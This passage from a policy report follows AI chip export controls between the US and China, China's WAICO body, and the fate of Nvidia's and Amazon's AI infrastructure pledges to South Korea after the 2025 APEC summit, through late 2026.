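The first deliveries, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. Each company reportedly had American licences for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products to China under licence in its third quarter. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, and it left such sales out of its forecast (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

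Both sides of the American debate over export controls can find support in this episode. Nvidia has long argued that the controls push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips, and Beijing's caution about the H200 fits that view, because it came after years of American restrictions. But it also means that lifting a ban may not win back the market. Supporters of the controls can add that China bought H200s to relieve a shortage of chips for training, which suggests the controls had been slowing its AI companies.

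Before the next APEC summit, Trump and Xi met twice more, in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the results of these meetings as new bodies for trade and investment, a 30-billion-dollar framework for reducing tariffs, and better communication about the risks of AI. Ng reported no agreement on advanced chips. The two governments also extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The Board of Trade, one of the new bodies, resulted from the May summit and held its first meeting by video in November.

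### New restrictions and the Shenzhen meeting

On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US government released a rule to close a gap in its export controls. The controls had focused on where chips were shipped, so a Chinese company could still rent time over the internet on banned chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia.

The rule has two main parts, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres now need an American licence to use advanced AI chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. The United States also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to qualifying American companies in those countries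 are exempt, but the sender must report them.

Four of these five countries are APEC members. South Korea is not on the list, but a Korean data centre with a large Chinese customer could still need a licence under the first part. This matters to the South Korean government, which wants to attract foreign AI companies to Korean data centres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen that before, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the truce's extension in September, so his department was involved in both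 the truce and the new restrictions.

China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met for about an hour. They were friendly in public but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Trump said he would ask Xi to buy more from American farmers. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI chips or export controls.

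Nvidia has also come under pressure in Washington. Huang resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. He was back in charge by 3 December, when senators from both parties questioned him about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The hearing makes further loosening of controls less likely for now. A year after Busan, China had no permission to buy Blackwell chips, its supply of H200s had stopped, and its companies faced tighter limits on renting chips abroad.

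### China's world AI organisation

Xi used the leaders' meeting in Gyeongju to promote the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed in July 2025. In his remarks on 1 November, he said its purpose was to provide the world with "public goods on AI". He also wanted AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair" and offered to help APEC members improve people's understanding of AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders’ Meeting*, 2025). Later that day, he and the other leaders adopted an AI Initiative that does not mention safety or fairness.

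A public good is something many can use without each paying for it, such as a published safety standard or an open-source model. China argues that poorer countries need such goods because a few rich countries and companies dominate AI. Xi has presented WAICO as an answer to a call from the "Global South" (developing countries). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, similarly said at WAICO's launch that every nation needed "a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

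The United States objects to the whole approach. In Japan on 28 October, three days before the APEC leaders met, Kratsios said, "We reject global governance of AI innovation." He wanted bilateral agreements instead, such as the Technology Prosperity Deals. Such agreements let Washington choose its partners and keep control of its own rules. They also leave out most developing countries, which have less to offer, and China's argument for WAICO appeals to those same countries.

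The American position allows some talks with China, and in 2026 the two governments agreed to communicate better about AI risks. The position also allowed Washington to accept the AI Initiative, which leaves every member free to follow its own policy.

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The organisation is independent and based there, and its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", the phrase Xi had used in Gyeongju (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO is not part of the United Nations.

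At least three founders of the AI governing body China established are APEC members: China, Russia and Indonesia. There could be more, because Xinhua and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) together name only ten of the 29. The other seven named are Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Neither the United States nor South Korea is among the ten.

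WAICO has a treaty and a headquarters, which APEC's AI programme lacks, but it has produced little so far. The clearest offer at its launch was China's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Xinhua's accounts of the agreement do not mention any power to make binding rules. Members do not have to give up American technology, although Indonesia and Brazil, both founders, have needed US licences for advanced AI chips since November. The American rule cites the risk of diversion, and there is no sign that their WAICO membership was a factor.

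## Chips, data centres and the business summit in Korea

Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to South Korea, although export controls kept them out of China. On 31 October 2025, as the APEC leaders began their meeting, Nvidia announced plans with the Korean government and four Korean companies to install more than 260,000 of its GPUs. Two days earlier, Amazon had promised new data centres near Seoul. Both plans match the AI Initiative's call for private investment in infrastructure, but no APEC body oversees them.

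### Who is to get the GPUs

In its release on the plans (2025), Nvidia listed five buyers.

| Buyer | GPUs | Planned use |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean government | about 50,000 | Computing power for research institutes, start-ups and AI companies |
| Samsung Electronics | over 50,000 | Chip manufacturing, and robots for the home |
| SK Group | over 50,000 | Chip research and production, and computing power to rent out |
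| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Self-driving cars, factories and chips for vehicles |
| Naver Cloud | over 60,000 | AI models for particular fields, such as shipbuilding and security |

Samsung and SK want to use much of the computing power to make chips. Both plan to build "digital twins", virtual copies of a factory where engineers can test changes before stopping a real production line. Hyundai's plans centre on physical AI, the industry's term for AI that controls machines such as robots and cars. Nvidia expected its work with Hyundai and the government to lead to about $3 billion of investment in this field.

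The government's share of the GPUs was also meant for its sovereign AI programme, in which Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage were developing Korean language models at the time of the summit. The total of 260,000 GPUs combines chips of quite different power, since Naver and SK Telecom will partly use the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia aims at robotics and simulation.

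South Korea had about 65,000 AI chips at the time, according to *How 260,000 Nvidia chips could redefine Korea's AI ambitions* (Jo, 2025). The new chips would bring the total to around 325,000, five times as many. Ha Jung-woo, the president's secretary for AI, said this would put the country third in the world. He cited an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the United States had about 20 million.

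Im Moonyeong, vice-chair of South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, said third place meant little because the United States had, by his estimate, about 10 million GPUs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *GPUs Are the Core Components in the AI Era*. Even that lower figure was about 30 times the number Korea would have. Ha's ranking also compared a Korean total that might not be reached until 2030 with other countries' 2025 totals.

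### How firm the pledge was

Nvidia worded its announcement loosely. It gave the government's share as "over 50,000" GPUs at the top and "up to 50,000" further down. It also said SK's site "can host" more than 50,000, which describes the site's capacity rather than an order.

The only number for the government that looked firm was a first batch of 13,000 GPUs, which Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao were to install, with the rest to follow over "the next several years". In a separate release on SK (2025), Nvidia said that the first phase of SK's site should be complete by late 2027 and that SK Telecom's cloud service for industry would start with just over 2,000 GPUs. In a note at the end, Nvidia warned readers not to take its statements as a "commitment, promise, or legal obligation". Companies often add such notes, so this one doesn't indicate particular doubts about Korea, but it does confirm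 that the release was not a contract.

Nvidia also gave no contract value. Jo put the deal at up to $10 billion and the price of a GPU at up to $70,000. At that price, 260,000 GPUs would cost $18.2 billion, while $10 billion works out to an average of about $38,000 each. The cheaper models in the mix may explain some of the gap, but the estimate is clearly rough.

The announcement was therefore closer to five customers' purchasing plans than to a single sale. It still had some value for the buyers, because GPUs were scarce and Nvidia had publicly said it would supply these customers. Nvidia also had reason to keep its word, because it depends on Samsung and SK hynix, to which it sells GPUs, for high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory. A Blackwell chip can need up to eight stacks of it, so 260,000 chips could need about two million.

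### How much electricity the GPUs need

Nvidia's standard server with eight B200 GPUs, a leading Blackwell model, draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.79 kilowatts per GPU. This includes the server's other processors and its fans. The building needs more power for cooling and other equipment. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that its Asia-Pacific data centres used 1.25 times as much electricity in 2025 as their computing equipment alone. The calculation for all the GPUs is then:

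260,000 × 1.79 kW × 1.25 ≈ 580 megawatts

This estimate assumes that every GPU is a B200, that all of them run at full power, and that Korean sites are about as efficient as Amazon's. The true figure is probably lower, because the RTX PRO 6000 uses less power and few data centres run at full load all the time.

South Korea's demand for electricity peaked at about 97 gigawatts in the summer of 2024, so the GPUs would add about 0.6%. The country can generate enough power for them, but delivering it to particular places is harder, especially around Seoul, where demand is high and new transmission lines take years to build. Since June 2024, Korean law has required a study of the effects on the grid before a new site can draw 10 megawatts or more. A data centre with 50,000 B200s would need about 110 megawatts.

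Huang called South Korea one of the few countries with the energy capacity and land for AI infrastructure on this scale. An industry analyst quoted by Jo doubted that Korea could sustain so much computing, and Raymond Teh, Nvidia's head for the Asia-Pacific region, acknowledged the problem. Huang seems right about total national power capacity, but it is still unclear whether the power will reach each site on time.

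### Amazon and the other foreign investors

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, met President Lee in Gyeongju on 29 October and promised to invest more than $5 billion in South Korea by 2031, including in new AI data centres in Incheon and the surrounding province of Gyeonggi. Lee's office called this the largest direct foreign investment in the country's history, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Amazon to invest US$5bil in South Korea’s AI data centres* (2025). The previous record was Amazon's $4 billion pledge in June for a data centre in the south-eastern city of Ulsan.

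The same day, seven foreign companies (AWS, Renault, Amkor, Corning, Air Liquide, Siemens Healthineers and Umicore) announced investments totalling $9 billion. Amazon's two pledges also add up to $9 billion, which Total Telecom gave as Amazon's total for Korea, but only the new $5 billion is included in both totals.

| Published figure | What it covers | New at the summit? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Amazon's plans for Incheon and Gyeonggi | Yes |
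| $4 billion | Amazon's data centre with SK in Ulsan | No, announced in June 2025 |
| $9 billion | Both of Amazon's pledges | Partly |
| $9 billion | Seven companies, including Amazon's new $5 billion | Presented as new |
| $40 billion | Amazon's plans in 14 APEC economies, 2025–2028 | No |

Two other published figures appear to be ten times too high. The English text on the government's smartcity.go.kr put Amazon's new investment at more than $50 billion, but its own summary gave 7 trillion won, or about $5 billion. Particle.news' *AWS Leads $9 Billion Investment Wave in Korea* classed $6.6 billion of the seven companies' money as foreign direct investment. The Korea Times' *AWS, global firms to invest $9 bil. in Korea* (2025) put the direct investment the companies had formally reported to the government at $660 million. The lower figure is more plausible, because Korean uses units of 100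 million for large numbers and translators can easily add or drop a zero.

If so, the companies had formally reported only about 7% of the headline sum for the near future, and the rest depended on their decisions over the following years. Apart from Amazon, they mostly work in fields such as cars, glass, industrial gases and medical equipment, so at most $5 billion of the $9 billion was for AI data centres.

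At the 2023 APEC summit, the White House (2023) listed an Amazon Web Services plan to invest $5.88 billion in South Korea by 2027. It is unclear whether the Ulsan project counts towards that sum. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest Another $5 Billion in South Korea Data Centers* (2025) reported that the money promised in Gyeongju came on top of the Ulsan project, so it seems to add to the June plan.

Coverage of Amazon's pledge mentioned OpenAI's agreement with Samsung and SK to develop two data centres in Korea, but that agreement was not part of the summit. Parameter dated it to earlier in October.

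### AI, growth and jobs at the APEC CEO Summit

Huang and Garman spoke at business events around the APEC CEO Summit, a yearly conference for company heads held alongside the leaders' meeting. Lee had opened the discussion of AI there on 29 October.

Huang argued on 31 October that few countries had what physical AI requires, but that South Korea did because it combined software and AI skills with a strong manufacturing base (The Korea Daily's *Nvidia bets big on Korea’s AI future with 260,000 Blackwell processors*). A country with many factories can collect data from real machines and test robots where they will work. Huang also said it was vital to build Korea's AI "ecosystem" and not just its infrastructure (Nvidia's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*). This was sensible advice, since GPUs are of little use without people who can write software for them, but it also suited Nvidia,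 which sells both GPUs and software.

Garman said that Amazon's $40 billion investment in 14 APEC economies outside the United States would add $45 billion to American output and benefit all of APEC, according to a report carried by DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster. Amazon describes the $40 billion as "previously announced". The $45 billion is a company projection of growth in the United States, so it is weak evidence for benefits elsewhere. In South Korea, AWS expects its operations to contribute about 15.6 trillion won to output between 2023 and 2027, according to The Investor.

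The speakers agreed that Korea should build more AI infrastructure but agreed less about what it would achieve. Lee hoped to make the country the world's third AI power. Huang told reporters that the goal was "ambitious" but saw no reason why Korea could not reach it (The Peninsula). Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the AI start-up Upstage, called the GPUs a first step towards AI sovereignty and compared their number with the 300,000 he said Meta had. Upstage was then taking part in the government's language-model programme, so it stood to gain from the GPUs.

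Im was again more cautious, pointing out that Nvidia had an effective monopoly on GPUs. This is a serious objection to claims of sovereignty. Even with the chips in the country, Korea would need Nvidia for replacements and US permission to import them. Amazon's data centres would give Korea even less control, because an American company would run them.

Coverage of these speeches focused much more on investment than on jobs. Nvidia put "Jobs" in the title of its release on the GPUs but did not estimate how many it expected. Its release on SK gave one example of how work might change. SK hynix plans to give more than 40,000 employees AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to help them solve problems faster. Nvidia did not discuss whether SK hynix would then need fewer people. The leaders addressed that possibility the next day by including retraining in the AI Initiative.

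### What the government had received by December 2026

The government's GPUs are the easiest to track because they are publicly funded. The government plans to buy 35,000 directly and obtain the other 15,000 through the National AI Computing Center. Ahn Se-jun (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"* that by 13 November 2026 it had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 and expected the remaining 14,000 by early 2027.

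The science ministry measures these amounts in B200 equivalents, the number of B200s that would provide the same computing power, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one. Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입* (2026) reported that the year's purchases came to about 19,000 B200 equivalents and that the first Vera Rubin systems had reached Korea.

The first 10,000 or so GPUs came from an extra budget that South Korea's parliament had passed months before the summit, so they did not result from the Gyeongju pledge. In November, vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said they had arrived and were in use (CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies*, 2026). But Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* cited industry sources who said only 51.8% of 10,104 were in use in September, which would have left nearly 4,900 idle.

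Both accounts could be true if Ryu meant that the ministry had assigned the GPUs to projects, or if use rose quickly in the autumn. The GPUs had gone to 215 projects, and a research team may hold its GPUs for weeks while it prepares its data. But if the low figure is right, the shortage of GPUs was no longer the main obstacle for many of these projects.

The price per chip has risen. In June 2026, the government chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice to supply 10,000 GPUs for about 2 trillion won (Choi Ho, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). That is about 200 million won each, twice the highest price Jo gave in 2025. The 2027 budget proposal allows about 385 million won per GPU. The government plans to buy only Vera Rubin chips in the next purchase (Choi, 2026, *정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인*).

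Computing power may not have become more expensive. If the 19,000 B200 equivalents reported by Edaily are the same purchase as the 10,000 GPUs, the government paid about 105 million won for each equivalent, close to Jo's price. The ministry's way of counting is sensible for measuring value, but it also means the government could reach its target of 50,000 with far fewer physical chips.

### The National AI Computing Center

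The National AI Computing Center is a public–private data centre in Haenam, at the country's south-western tip. It is meant to sell computing power to companies, universities and research institutes at reasonable prices. The project predates the summit. The government's call for operators closed on 21 October 2025, with a group led by Samsung SDS as the only bidder (Ahn, 2026, *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*). The group also includes Naver Cloud, Kakao, KT and Samsung Electronics.

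Construction began on 3 August 2026, two months after the government and the companies set up a joint firm to build and run the centre. The project is expected to cost 2.5 trillion won (Park Jong-jin, 2026, *'AI 고속도로' 깐다*). The centre is meant to have 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028 (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽*). Before then, some of its computing power is due to become available in 2027 at Samsung SDS's existing data centres.

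The Samsung SDS group proposed Haenam in its bid. The site suits a data centre because it has plenty of renewable energy and room to expand. Amazon's planned sites, by contrast, are close to Seoul. The joint firm has applied to the Korea Electric Power Corporation for electricity and is laying water pipes. The centre will also have an area for testing Korean-designed AI chips. This offers a little protection against dependence on Nvidia, and could matter more in the long run than the centre's share of GPUs.

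### The companies' sites

The four companies account for 210,000 of the 260,000 GPUs, but they have not published a combined count of how many they have installed. Their building plans suggest that most of the capacity will come in 2027 or later.

Naver has the most detailed schedule. It plans to start with 55 megawatts at its data centre in Sejong in 2027, grow to 200 megawatts by 2028 and eventually reach a gigawatt, according to Tech Times' *Naver, Nvidia Seal 1GW AI Factory Plan* (2026). On the estimate above, Naver's full share of 60,000 B200s would need about 134 megawatts, which is more than the first stage would provide but less than the second. Nvidia paid 1.34 trillion won, about $1 billion, for 4.13% of Naver on 6 November. The investment gives Naver money for the project, so Nvidia is helping to finance one of its own customers.

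Samsung SDS has begun building a data centre in Gumi, in the same province as Gyeongju. It is due to be completed by the end of 2028 with a capacity of 60 megawatts, which could later double (Nam Hyun-woo, 2026, *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*). At full size it could hold roughly 54,000 B200 GPUs, close to Samsung's share of the pledge, though it is unclear whether Samsung intends to put its pledged GPUs there.

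SK's first phase is still scheduled for late 2027, the date given in Nvidia's original release. Huang agreed to further projects with SK and other Korean companies during a visit in June 2026 (The Business Times' *Nvidia clinches deals with South Korean giants including SK Group*, 2026). One was a new data centre with LG, which had no share of the 260,000 GPUs (Nvidia's *Seoul Purpose*). These agreements show continued interest but do not confirm any deliveries.

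Huang's resignation on 12 November raised doubts about the pledge. Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals had been "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and an industry official said that companies might need to check whether verbal promises would lead to deliveries (Nam, 2026, *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*). The science ministry called a meeting with Nvidia's Korean branch the next day. A ministry official said afterwards that the company, not Huang personally, had made the pledge (Ahn, 2026, *과기정통부, 2차관 주재 긴급 점검회의*).

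The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026) described the plan as "up to" 260,000 GPUs, whereas Nvidia had originally promised "over" 260,000. The confirmation eased the immediate worry about supply. The government's purchases were never at much risk, because it buys through cloud companies with money from the budget, but companies' own purchases of 210,000 GPUs are less certain.

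Amazon's new sites are the hardest to assess because there is little public information about construction in Incheon or Gyeonggi. In a disclosure on a government security portal, AWS Korea repeated its plan to invest another 7 trillion won by 2031 and put its total investment at 12.6 trillion won, The Investor reported. Amazon still has five years to complete the investment.
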